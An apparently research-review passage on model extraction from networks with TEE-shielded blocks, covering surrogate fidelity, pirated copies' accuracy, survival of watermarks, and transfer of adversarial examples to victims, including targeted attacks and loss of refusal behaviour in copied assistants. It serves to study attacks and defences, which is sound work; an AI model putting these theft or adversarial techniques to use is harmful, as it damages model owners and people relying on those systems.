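Any such measurement would need a baseline. Suppose a surrogate of the skin-cancer app agrees with the original on 93 percent of ordinary photographs. If the company retrained its network with new random seeds and the two versions agreed on 99 percent, the surrogate would be a rather loose copy. If they agreed on only 90 percent, the surrogate would be closer to the original than the retrained network is.

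Companies have a practical reason to measure how often models agree, because an updated model that changes its answers without becoming more accurate can disrupt other systems that rely on those answers. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that two models can disagree often even when they learn from the same data, a problem known in industry as predictive churn.

The baseline has to be measured on the same inputs as the fidelity score. On Fashion-MNIST, 67 percent agreement would be very poor for test images, but for adversarial images it would be typical of networks from repeated training runs. The choice of ordinary test examples also matters. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), changing the split between training and test data moved the rate of changed answers by up to 5.6 percentage points for the same method and dataset.

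For a shielded block, the fairest comparison is to keep the prefix and suffix fixed and retrain only the block on the company's original data. If the whole network were retrained instead, a surrogate could beat that baseline without copying the block well, because it inherits most of the victim's layers. The company or a researcher with the training data can run the block-only comparison, but a phone's owner usually can't.

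Stanton and colleagues used a different control to test whether agreement came from imitation. For each student, they trained a second student by the same method to imitate an independent teacher. In many cases, the second student agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as that teacher's own student did. Much of the apparent fidelity therefore came from the student and teacher both being good at the task.

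When a victim's answers vary at random, its agreement with a copy needs one more correction. Moshruba and Parsa also copied spiking networks, which turn each image into random pulses and may give different answers to the same image. They estimated the best agreement any copy could achieve by asking the victim about each image 25 times and measuring how often it gave its most common answer. For a digit network on noise images, this was 63.6 percent. One copy agreed with the network on 37.8 percent of noise images, which is 59 percent of that maximum. Relative to what was achievable, it did about as well as the same attack's copy of a conventional network, which agreed with its victim on 60 percent.

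## Copying a product: when task accuracy is enough

Someone who wants to sell a pirated skin-cancer app needs it to be accurate, not to match the original for its own sake. A log of boundary activations is arguably enough for this purpose, because it comes from the same inputs that customers give the product, and the product's value depends on how well it handles them. A replacement block that works on those inputs therefore captures most of that value, regardless of how it handles cartoons or static.

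### What customers pay for

Let D(x) be how often input x turns up in use, and v(x) how much better a right answer to x is than a wrong one. Compared with an app that is always wrong, the product is then worth

Σ D(x) · v(x) · [the answer to x is right]

per use, where the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An input that never turns up adds nothing to the sum. If v(x) is the same for every input, the sum is just v times the task accuracy, which is why accuracy is the natural measure of this kind of theft.

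Most customers judge an app by what it does with their own photographs. Some also care how it handles inputs they may never give it. A hospital, for example, might want to know what the app does with a damaged image before signing a contract.

The earlier bounds also limit how much accuracy the pirate can lose. If the surrogate agrees with the victim on 97 percent of customers' photographs, its accuracy is at most 3 percentage points lower than the victim's.

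### How accurate copies have become

Copies of whole networks came close to their victims' accuracy years ago. In the earlier example from Jagielski and colleagues, a copy of a photograph classifier (CIFAR-10) made with 4,000 queries was 93.29 percent accurate, compared with 95.75 percent for the victim. A copy of a network that reads house numbers (SVHN), made with the same number of queries, was 97.07 percent accurate, compared with 97.36 percent for the victim.

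Their copier had all of the victim's training images, though not the labels, and a thief might not have those images. The copy learned from its own predictions for the images the copier hadn't queried. Without this step, the same 4,000 queries gave only 86.51 and 94.25 percent. The owner of a phone with a shielded block doesn't need this step, since every recorded input comes with the block's output.

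They also tried a much larger victim, trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Its top five guesses on ImageNet included the right answer 97.2 percent of the time. A copy trained on its answers to all 1.3 million public training images reached 94.3 percent, while the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels reached 93.7. Using the victim's answers therefore added about half a point, or 1.3 points when the copier had only a tenth of the images. A copy's accuracy should be compared with what the copier could have achieved without the victim. Copying helps most where labels are scarce, as they are for medical diagnoses.

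Later experiments show how much a copy's accuracy depends on what the attacker sees. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied networks for three collections of photographs. They trained some copies on real images and others on synthetic images generated during the attack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Collection | Victim | Copy, real images, all probabilities | Copy, real images, top answer only | Copy, synthetic images |
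|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 89.5 | 86.9 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.0 | 65.3 | 59.5 | 30.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50.0 | 48.5 | 36.4 | 12.2 |

Richer outputs produced better copies, and real images worked much better than synthetic ones on the two harder datasets, even though the synthetic attack used 20 million queries on CIFAR. Someone with a log of boundary activations has both advantages, because they have real inputs and perhaps thousands of values for each.

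The usual way to copy a large language model is now to fine-tune a smaller model on its outputs. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that this replicates the large model's capabilities at a fraction of the original training cost. However, the position of the hidden layers can matter more than the method. Huang and colleagues' surrogates kept most of a language model's benchmark score when the researchers hid its last layer, but almost none when they hid two early layers.

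### How close counts as stolen

People who design defences have to decide when a copy is good enough to count as a theft. Zhou and colleagues do this with a security game, a device from cryptography that fixes what an attacker receives and what counts as winning. Their attacker knows the network's design, the public model that the company started from, and the protection scheme, but not its secret keys. The attacker also gets a limited number of recordings of the disguised computation and a limited set of labelled examples. Any method that runs in polynomial time is allowed. The attacker then hands in a surrogate and wins if, on the same test set,

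accuracy of the surrogate ≥ accuracy of the victim − δ.

For classification, they set δ to 0.05, so a surrogate within five percentage points of the victim counts as a successful theft.

By this standard the older schemes did badly. Zhou and colleagues attacked five published schemes, and a sixth that combines their techniques, on ten model-task pairs. The surrogates' average accuracy was between 90.0 and 90.6 percent, depending on the scheme. An attacker who had the victim's weights averaged 91.1 percent, and one who fine-tuned the public model on the same few labelled examples, without the recordings, averaged 62.5 percent. All 60 surrogates came within three percentage points of the attacker who had the weights. Zhou and colleagues' new scheme lowered the surrogates' average to 62.2 percent, but they tested it only against an attack designed for the older schemes.

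These surrogates contain the victim's weights, recovered almost exactly. Nobody fitted a new block to recorded activations, so the figures don't indicate how accurate a replacement block would be. The same definition of success still applies to replacement blocks.

A five-point drop in accuracy matters more for some products than for others. If the victim is 97 percent accurate, it makes 3 mistakes in 100, and a surrogate at 92 percent makes 8. If the victim is 70 percent accurate, the same drop raises the mistakes from 30 to 35, which few customers would notice. Coming within five points of the victim's accuracy is also weak evidence of fidelity. By the bounds given earlier, a victim at 91 percent and a surrogate at 86 could agree on anywhere from 77 to 95 percent of inputs.

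*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, which also concerns recovered weights, reports both measures. The accuracy of its recovered classifiers differed from the victims' by at most 1.59 points, while their agreement with the victims ranged from 94.39 to 99.54 percent. In the worst case, more than one answer in twenty changed, but a pirate could ignore those changes because they had little effect on accuracy.

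### Rare cases, other customers and changing inputs

Accuracy doesn't measure a surrogate's value when some answers matter far more than others. Suppose one photograph in 2,000 shows a rare form of melanoma, and missing it does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary mistakes. A log of 10,000 photographs contains about five examples, which may be too few for the surrogate to learn from. Missing every case would lower its accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points but do as much harm as getting half of all ordinary moles wrong.

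Copies are also likely to be worst at these cases, since Jagielski and colleagues found agreement easiest to achieve on typical examples. A rare mistake can have very serious consequences in some of the products that have to run on the customer's own hardware. Saini and colleagues mention autonomous driving and robotics, which need an immediate response and can't depend on a remote server.

This seems to be the most serious objection to the argument, but it applies to some products much more than others. In an app that sorts holiday photographs, no single mistake does much harm. The original may also be poor at rare cases, because its maker had few examples of them too. A copy can also sell for more than it is worth. Customers who can't tell that it misses a rare melanoma may pay full price for it, and the original's maker loses the sale whether or not the copy is as good.

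#### Inputs from other people

One phone's log samples only one customer's inputs. It might contain a few dozen photos of moles on one person's skin, all taken with the same camera, while the pirate's customers have different skin and different cameras. So, strictly speaking, the logged inputs don't come from the deployment distribution unless the pirate pools the logs of many users.

How much accuracy the copy loses depends on how narrow the log is. Mei and colleagues trained copies on photographs from collections other than the victim's own. For the CIFAR-10 network, images from CIFAR-100 lowered the copy's accuracy from 86.9 to 82.3 percent, but two other collections raised it slightly, to 87.8 and 87.5. For the CIFAR-100 network, images from CIFAR-10, which cover only ten kinds of object, lowered it from 65.3 to 59.2 percent, while Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 kinds, gave 65.4. Variety seems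 to have mattered more than an exact match to the victim's images. But all these collections show everyday objects, and a log of one person's moles could be much narrower.

#### Refusals

A company may train its assistant to refuse requests for help making poisons. If the person who keeps the log never makes such a request, the replacement block gets no examples of a refusal. The surrogate might comply when asked for such help, or it might still refuse, because the exposed layers may produce part of the refusal behavior or because the block processes harmful requests much like others in the log.

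Some of the pirate's customers would be happy with that, but a business that puts the assistant in front of the public would not, because it pays partly for the refusals, even if they are rare. A harmful request is another rare input that is costly to get wrong. The product's market value does not account for the people a compliant assistant could harm, because they are not customers.

#### Drift

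The inputs also change over time, as new phones come with new cameras. This makes the original less accurate too, because its maker trained it on older photographs. The copy falls behind only if it loses accuracy faster, which it may. In the earlier example of a linear block, a badly wrong coefficient added an error of only 0.001 on ordinary inputs, because activations hardly varied in that direction. If a new camera makes them vary a hundred times more, the copy's added error becomes 0.1, which the original block doesn't have.

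A pirate who still has the original app can record the new inputs and retrain the block after each update. Drift therefore makes more work for the pirate but doesn't prevent piracy.

### Watermarks that a copy may not inherit

A watermark is one common way for an owner to prove that a rival's app is a copy. The owner trains the original network to give particular answers to a secret set of odd inputs, called triggers, then later sends the triggers to the suspect model and counts the matching answers. Customers never send these inputs, so a log of ordinary use doesn't contain them.

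Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, tested what happens to such marks. Their main subject is a type of classifier that represents each input as a very long vector, but they ran the same tests on conventional neural networks. Each network learned 50 triggers with randomly chosen answers. The copier then queried it on ordinary inputs only and trained a fresh network on its answers. These are the averages for the conventional networks:

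| Task | Agreement with victim | Accuracy lost (points) | Triggers matched, of 50 | Expected by chance | Needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 14 |
| Clothing | 91.6% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 14 |
| Spoken letters | 93.5% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 8 |
| Movement, from phone sensors | 90.8% | 4.7 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 18 |

The last column is the number of matches that an unrelated model would reach less than once in a thousand tests. The victims matched at least 49.7 triggers on average, and the copies matched about as many as an unrelated model would. All four copies lost less than five points of accuracy, so they would count as successful thefts in Zhou and colleagues' game, and the owner could not have identified any of them. The mark also disappeared from every copy of the other classifiers. When Poursiami and colleagues trained the marked neural networks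 further on ordinary data instead of copying them, the marks survived almost intact.

The explanation is that the copier's queries never reached the region where the triggers lie, and the same explanation applies to any unusual input. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, prove a simple version of this for linear models. If the outputs the copier collects are all orthogonal to the marked outputs, no copy inferred from them can reproduce the mark.

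Mei and colleagues found the same loss with a mark made of text stamped on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the mark worked every time in the victim, but only 1.2 percent of the time in copies trained on probabilities for real images, and never in copies trained on top answers. It worked 84.8 percent of the time in copies trained on synthetic images, presumably because those images strayed much further from ordinary photographs. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) reports that querying the victim with its own training images made the copy more accurate but weakened the mark.

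#### Marks that carried over

Other experiments had mixed results. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, compared five watermarking methods in copies trained on the victim's answers to its ordinary training images. When the triggers were unrelated pictures, the marks worked 18 to 69 percent of the time in copies of one kind of network and 27.5 to 96.5 percent of the time in copies of another. All the triggers in these tests had the same target answer. This could explain part of the difference from Poursiami and colleagues' results, because a copy may learn a general tendency to put strange pictures in one class more easily than it learns 50 random answers.

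How much of a mark survives copying also depends on the data. In *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), which tests networks that classify items in a graph, one mark worked perfectly in the originals but vanished from the copies on two datasets. On a third dataset, 55 to 70 percent of it survived, depending on the copying method. *NWaaS* (2025) reports that marks in image-processing networks carried over to copies with quite different designs. Those networks output a whole picture, which gives a copy much more to imitate than a single label. A replacement block that learns from long activation vectors also has more to imitate, so it might keep more of a mark than the copies in the table did.

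#### Marks designed to be copied

Owners can also tie the mark to ordinary inputs. While training their network, Mei and colleagues train a simulated stolen copy on its answers to ordinary photographs, and adjust the original until the simulated copy responds to the triggers. On CIFAR-10, the mark worked at least 97 percent of the time in real copies with the same design as the original, and 81 to 85 percent of the time in copies with two quite different designs. On CIFAR-100, it worked 69 percent of the time in copies trained only on top answers. *Class-feature Watermark* treats a varied set of unrelated images as an extra class and ties it to features that the network uses for its normal task. This mark worked at least 70 percent of the time in copies, even after the thief had tried to remove it.

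Language models present the same choice. *FPEdit* (2025) inserts secret pairs of prompts and responses, and concludes that whether they survive distillation depends critically on whether the copy's training data include them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* avoids this dependence by slightly shifting the word choices in the model's ordinary output, so that a copy trained on that output will pick up the shift.

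#### Evidence in the exposed layers

A surrogate with a replacement block is easier to trace to the victim than an entirely new copy, because its prefix and suffix are identical to the victim's unless the pirate retrains them. An owner who can open the suspect app can compare the weights. Even retraining might not hide the connection. *AttnDiff* (2026) identifies language models by how their attention layers respond, and its similarity scores were at least 0.987 between distilled models and the base models they started from.

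Such evidence shows where the exposed layers came from, but the company may not have made them. If the company built its app on a public model and left those layers unchanged, a match proves only that both apps use that model. If a pirate runs the surrogate on a server and sells only its answers, the owner cannot inspect the weights and has to rely on a mark that appears in the answers.

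## Adversarial examples made on an imperfect copy

Experiments have often found that adversarial examples that fool the surrogate also fool the victim. This is surprising because copies agree least with their originals on unusual inputs, and adversarial examples are unusual by design. A pirate can mostly ignore such inputs, since ordinary use would almost never produce a photograph altered pixel by pixel to change its diagnosis.

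In an early demonstration, Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained substitutes for models hosted by three companies, using only each model's top answer (*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, 2016). They made adversarial examples on the substitutes and sent them to the originals. The transfer rate, or the share that misled the original, was 84.24 percent for MetaMind's model, 96.19 percent for Amazon's and 88.94 percent for Google's. For Amazon and Google, the substitute was a logistic regression, far simpler than a deep network. The team chose its queries to trace the original's decision boundaries, not to make the substitute as accurate as possible.

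### Why the errors carry over

Part of the explanation is that an attack can succeed even when the two models disagree. An untargeted example works if the victim gives any wrong answer, while a targeted one works only if the victim gives the wrong answer the attacker chose.

Suppose a version of the skin-cancer app chooses among seven diagnoses, and an attacker has 100 doctored photographs that fool the surrogate. The victim gives the same wrong diagnosis as the surrogate on 40 of them, a different wrong diagnosis on 30, and the correct diagnosis on the other 30. The models agree on 40 percent of the photographs, but the untargeted transfer rate is 70 percent. If the app had only two diagnoses to choose from, each photograph would have just one wrong answer, and the two figures would be equal.

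Adversarial examples also stay close to ordinary inputs. A typical attack changes each pixel by a few percent of its range, so the altered photograph is much closer to a real photograph of a mole than static is. A replacement block that works on ordinary activations has a reasonable chance of working on slightly altered ones too.

The direction of the change matters as well. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, express this with a short calculation. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss, meaning the direction in which changing the pixels makes its answer worse fastest. An attacker with full access to the victim would move the image along g. A small step of length ε would then raise the loss by about ε‖g‖. An attacker with only a copy moves along the copy's gradient instead, which raises the victim's loss by about

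ε ‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If cos θ is 0.3, the attacker gets 30 percent of the full effect, or needs a change about three times as large. That is still far better than guessing. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the cosine between g and a random direction in that space is typically about 0.003.

The linear block from the earlier example shows that the gradient of a wrong replacement can still point in roughly the right direction. The original computes 3a₁ + a₂, and the least-norm replacement, a₁ + 2a₂, matches every record despite its wrong weights. Their gradients are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.71. If an attacker could move the activation in any direction, following the replacement's gradient would produce 71 percent of the greatest effect on the original that a step of the same size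 could have.

A good fit to the log makes it plausible that adversarial examples will transfer, but doesn't guarantee it. When a linear block's records are exact, the least-norm replacement keeps the part of the true gradient that lies along the recorded directions and drops the rest, so its gradient can't point the opposite way. Other replacements can point the opposite way even when they fit every record. For example, the weights (−5, 5) fit every record, but their cosine with the true weights is −0.45, so an attacker who followed them would push the original's output in the wrong direction.

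Demontis and colleagues tested their account on telling handwritten 8s from 9s and on detecting malicious Android apps. They trained the surrogates on separate data and did not query the victim. Examples transferred better when the two models' gradients were better aligned. The examples also did more damage when the victim had large gradients, which make its output sensitive to small input changes regardless of the surrogate.

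Adversarial examples made on simple surrogates transferred better, on average, than those made on complex surrogates of the same type, even when the surrogates were trained on only 20 percent of the available data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the smoother functions that simple models learn. A complex model's loss has bumps and dips that depend on its training set, and an example that exploits one of them may not work on another model. These surrogates were not trained on the victim's outputs, so they could not have copied it. Their examples transferred because both models had learned the same task.

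### Accuracy, fidelity and transfer on partly shielded networks

Zhang and colleagues ran the most relevant test for a shielded block, and their appendices give all three measures for each surrogate. They used five image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19) and four datasets, which makes 20 combinations. Three of the datasets contain everyday photographs, and the fourth, UTKFace, contains portraits labelled by race.

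To build each surrogate, Zhang and colleagues took a public pretrained network, copied the victim's exposed weights into it, and trained it on the victim's top predictions for a small set of images. They then made adversarial examples on the surrogate, changing no pixel by more than about 3 percent of its range, and counted how many misled the victim.

The table averages their results over the 20 combinations, in percent. TEESlice is their own defence.

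| What the TEE hides | Accuracy | Fidelity | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 80.5 | 87.6 | 99.7 |
| Random middle layers (SOTER) | 77.7 | 82.4 | 97.3 |
| Largest weights (Magnitude) | 72.1 | 76.8 | 88.3 |
| Non-linear steps, with other weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 81.4 | 92.5 | 98.2 |
| Private slices (TEESlice) | 29.4 | 29.6 | 12.0 |
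| The whole network | 23.8 | 23.9 | 15.4 |

With the last layer hidden, the surrogates' predictions differed from their victims' on about one in eight ordinary images, yet almost every adversarial example transferred. The transfer rate was 100 percent in 16 of the 20 cases.

The table leaves out Serdab, which hides the first four layers, because the paper's transfer figures for it are identical to its fidelity figures. This is presumably a copying error, and it leaves no usable transfer rate for a short block at the start of a network. A smaller oddity is that the surrogate's fidelity was as low as 93 percent in one case with nothing hidden, when it should have been an exact copy.

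Individual cases vary much more than the averages:

| Network and dataset | What the TEE hides | Accuracy | Fidelity | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | Last layer | 41.57 | 52.47 | 95.15 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | The whole network | 10.68 | 11.72 | 24.89 |
| AlexNet, STL-10 | Random middle layers | 37.60 | 39.91 | 58.45 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | Largest weights | 14.31 | 14.18 | 6.27 |
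| ResNet34, UTKFace | Largest weights | 45.87 | 44.96 | 8.90 |
| AlexNet, UTKFace | Private slices (TEESlice) | 52.27 | 53.45 | 2.62 |

The first surrogate misclassified most photographs and labeled almost half of them differently from the victim, but 95 percent of the adversarial examples made on it fooled the victim.

The two ResNet34 surrogates with the largest weights hidden failed by every measure. The fidelity of 45 percent on UTKFace was about the same as the 45.23 percent reached by a surrogate with the whole network hidden. The dataset has only four classes, so a model can agree with the victim fairly often without having learned much. The exposed weights gave the attacker no visible advantage in this case, perhaps because mixing two networks' weights within the same layers had damaged the surrogate and there were too few training images to repair it.

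Leaving out Serdab, the four older schemes produced 80 surrogates. Of these, 76 had fidelity above 50 percent, and all 76 had transfer rates of at least 81 percent. The other four had transfer rates between 6 and 64 percent. So a surrogate could be too poor to use for this purpose, but once its fidelity was moderate, raising it further did little to increase the transfer rate.

### What the shared layers contribute

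Most of these surrogates' weights came directly from the victim, which may explain much of the transfer. If only the last layer is hidden, that layer receives the same vector in both networks for every input, including an adversarial one. An attacker can search for a small change to a photograph of a melanoma that makes this vector resemble that of a harmless mole. The victim's last layer will then probably classify the photograph as harmless, even if the surrogate's last layer is a poor copy.

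A block in the middle of a network is a harder case. The layers before it still produce the same vector in both networks, but the replacement's errors can distort both the output and the gradient that the attacker follows.

The comparison with a fully hidden network doesn't isolate the effect of shared layers, because hiding everything also made the surrogates much less accurate. It does suggest that a common starting point isn't enough for adversarial examples to transfer. Zhang and colleagues started both the victims and the surrogates from public pretrained networks, yet few examples transferred when the surrogate had none of the victim's own weights.

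They also extended the hidden block backwards from the output, a few layers at a time, to find where the transfer rate fell to about the level for a fully hidden network. In 14 of the 20 cases, they had to hide the whole network. In the other six, the hidden part did 48 to 99.5 percent of the computation. Exposing even a few early layers of the victim therefore usually gave the attacker some advantage.

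The hidden layers of these surrogates learned from a small number of labels, not from boundary activations. A replacement trained on logged boundary activations would probably follow the original more closely near ordinary inputs, so its adversarial examples should transfer at least as well. But nobody has shown this, and the expectation is weakest for directions in which the recorded activations hardly vary. The replacement's coefficients can be badly wrong in those directions, and an attack on the replacement may exploit those errors.

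### TEESlice

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the older schemes to companies training the whole network on private data before deciding which part to hide, so the exposed layers also contain what the network learned from that data. TEESlice reverses the order. It starts with a public pretrained network, the backbone, whose exposed weights are never trained on private data. The company instead trains small additional pieces, called slices, each of which takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a later one.

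Training starts with many slices and repeatedly removes the least important ones, as long as accuracy stays within about 1 percent of the original network's. The slices and the backbone's non-linear steps run in the TEE. The GPU runs the backbone's linear steps on masked activations, so there are no readable boundary activations to record.

In the ResNet18 and VGG16 tests, this reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34 percent of its original value. The slices accounted for about 5 percent of the computation, averaged over 12 combinations of network and dataset. The older schemes with adjustable settings had to hide an average of 82 to 95 percent of the computation to bring a thief's accuracy down to the level seen with a fully hidden network. On a desktop computer, TEESlice ran about 18 times as fast, on average, as a network entirely inside the TEE, but 1.4 to 12 times slower than an unprotected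 one.

Transfer rates against TEESlice ranged from 1.5 to 27 percent, about the same as with the whole network hidden. The low rates fit the idea that transfer depends on shared private weights, since an attacker who copies the backbone gets only what was already public. But these surrogates also had low accuracy and fidelity, so the result doesn't show which factor explains the low rates. The paper also defines transfer in terms of the original network, and it isn't clear whether the same examples would mislead the TEESlice version that customers would use.

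Even a low transfer rate may be enough for an attacker who needs only one success. If each example has an independent 12 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 72 percent.

### Does transfer need fidelity?

Jagielski and colleagues argue that fidelity makes an attack more effective because more adversarial examples transfer to the victim. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* likewise describes a high-fidelity copy as "highly valuable for downstream adversarial applications". The claim is true almost by definition when fidelity is measured on the adversarial examples themselves, because an example that fools the surrogate has transferred if the victim gives the same answer. (The 67 percent agreement on adversarial pictures in the Fashion-MNIST experiment doesn't measure such transfer, because the pictures were made against the original.)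 The claim is more doubtful for fidelity on ordinary inputs, which is what papers usually report.

Zhang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence against the idea that higher-fidelity surrogates produce adversarial examples that transfer better, although they made the comparison for another purpose. They attacked TEESlice with surrogates of three designs: the TEESlice version, the public backbone alone, and the original victim's design. None of the surrogates contained the victim's private weights. In the 12 comparisons for the AlexNet and VGG victims, the surrogate with the victim's design had the highest transfer rate 11 times but the highest fidelity only once.

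For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the surrogate with the victim's design had 6.41 percent fidelity and a 24.73 percent transfer rate. The public backbone had almost three times the fidelity, 18.73 percent, but a lower transfer rate, 16.96 percent. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000, the more complex designs again had higher fidelity, but the surrogate with the victim's design had the highest transfer rate.

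Most of the surrogates in the 12 comparisons were poor copies, and the ranking might differ among good ones. Papernot and colleagues also found that the type, number and size of a substitute's layers had relatively little effect on their attack. Still, fidelity was a bad guide to which of these surrogates would be most useful. Someone building a replacement block automatically gets part of the benefit of matching the victim's design, because the exposed layers already have it.

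Moshruba and Parsa also found that copies could match their victims on ordinary inputs and still be worse for making targeted examples. In most settings, their spiking networks, whose answers are partly random, were about as easy to copy as conventional networks when judged by ordinary test images. But targeted examples transferred to the spiking networks 54 percent less often on average, and agreement on random inputs was 38 percent lower.

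Much of this difference came from the randomness. When the attacker asked about each digit image five times and kept the most common answer, targeted transfer rose to the level for a conventional network. A 6 percent gap in agreement on ordinary test digits remained, so equal transfer didn't require equal fidelity. Moshruba and Parsa warn that the randomness may also inflate untargeted transfer, because a spiking network may change its answer to an image even if the attack has no effect.

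Together, these results support a weaker claim than Jagielski and colleagues make. A surrogate that has learned almost nothing about the task is a poor source of adversarial examples, but a more faithful surrogate isn't reliably a better one. Researchers could test the link between fidelity and transfer directly by keeping the exposed layers and the block's design fixed, training replacements on logs of increasing size, and comparing each one's fidelity with its transfer rate. Baltz and colleagues, who studied how much equally faithful copies can differ, leave transfer as an open question.

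### Choosing the victim's wrong answer

Targeted examples are a stricter test because, as Moshruba and Parsa explain, the copy must also capture which class lies beyond each decision boundary. A phone thief needs a targeted example to make a face-recognition system accept them as the owner, because being mistaken for another stranger would not unlock the phone.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, measured targeted transfer between independently trained networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They made adversarial examples on two versions of ResNet50 and tried them on other networks, using the same attack method throughout. One version was ordinary, and the other, which they call "slightly robust", was trained to resist very small adversarial changes. The table gives the percentage of examples that produced the chosen wrong answer.

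| Victim | Made on ordinary ResNet50 | Made on slightly robust ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 |

The first three victims are convolutional networks, like ResNet50, while ViT and CLIP are transformers, which have a very different design. Examples from the ordinary network transferred poorly to both transformers and to ResNet50V2, a close relative of the source, so a similar design doesn't guarantee targeted transfer.

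Adversarial examples made on the slightly robust network worked better against every victim, although its special training made it less like them in one respect. Springer and colleagues suggest that it relies on visual features that many networks share, while two ordinary networks may have few sensitive features in common. To test this, they altered one image until the source network represented it much like a second image, then checked whether other networks also represented the two images similarly. With an ordinary source, the similarity was weak in most of the other networks. A slightly robust source increased it in every network they tested, but too much robustness reduced it again.

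This is evidence that a surrogate's differences from the victim can make it better for an attack. It doesn't test fidelity directly, because Springer and colleagues did not compare fidelity and none of their source networks was a copy of a victim.

A later result seems to conflict with theirs. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 image classifiers that have defences against adversarial examples by their robustness to a standard set of attacks. It uses one classifier from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate to attack the others in nine ways. The correlations between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer rate ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and the paper concludes that robustness was not a significant factor.

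With only ten surrogates, however, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also compares defended networks with each other, whereas the biggest gain in the 2021 experiments came from replacing an ordinary source with a slightly robust one. The conflict is sharper for defended victims, because Springer and colleagues found that targeted examples transferred to them much more often as the source became more robust.

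Zhang and colleagues counted any change that misled the victim as a success, so their near-perfect transfer rates for partly shielded networks are little evidence of how well targeted examples transfer. Shared layers should help targeted examples transfer too, but perhaps less, since the replacement must also reproduce the relations between the wrong answers.

### Language models

All the transfer rates above come from classifiers, mostly of images. Zhang and colleagues also tried TEESlice on BART, a language model, using three text-classification tasks. The surrogates averaged 55.5 percent accuracy, compared with 56.1 percent when the TEE hid the whole model and 81.5 percent when it hid nothing. This suggests that TEESlice can prevent theft of a language model's abilities, but the paper reports no transfer rates for adversarial text.

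The image results may not carry over to text. An attacker can change every pixel by 3 percent without anyone noticing, but has to change text by whole words or characters, which a reader may see. The gradient is less useful for text, because a small step along it usually doesn't land on another word. An untargeted attack on a model that generates text is hard to define, because many replies to the same prompt can be acceptable. An attacker who wants a particular forbidden reply has a targeted goal, which requires the victim to produce a series of suitable words rather than a single wrong label.
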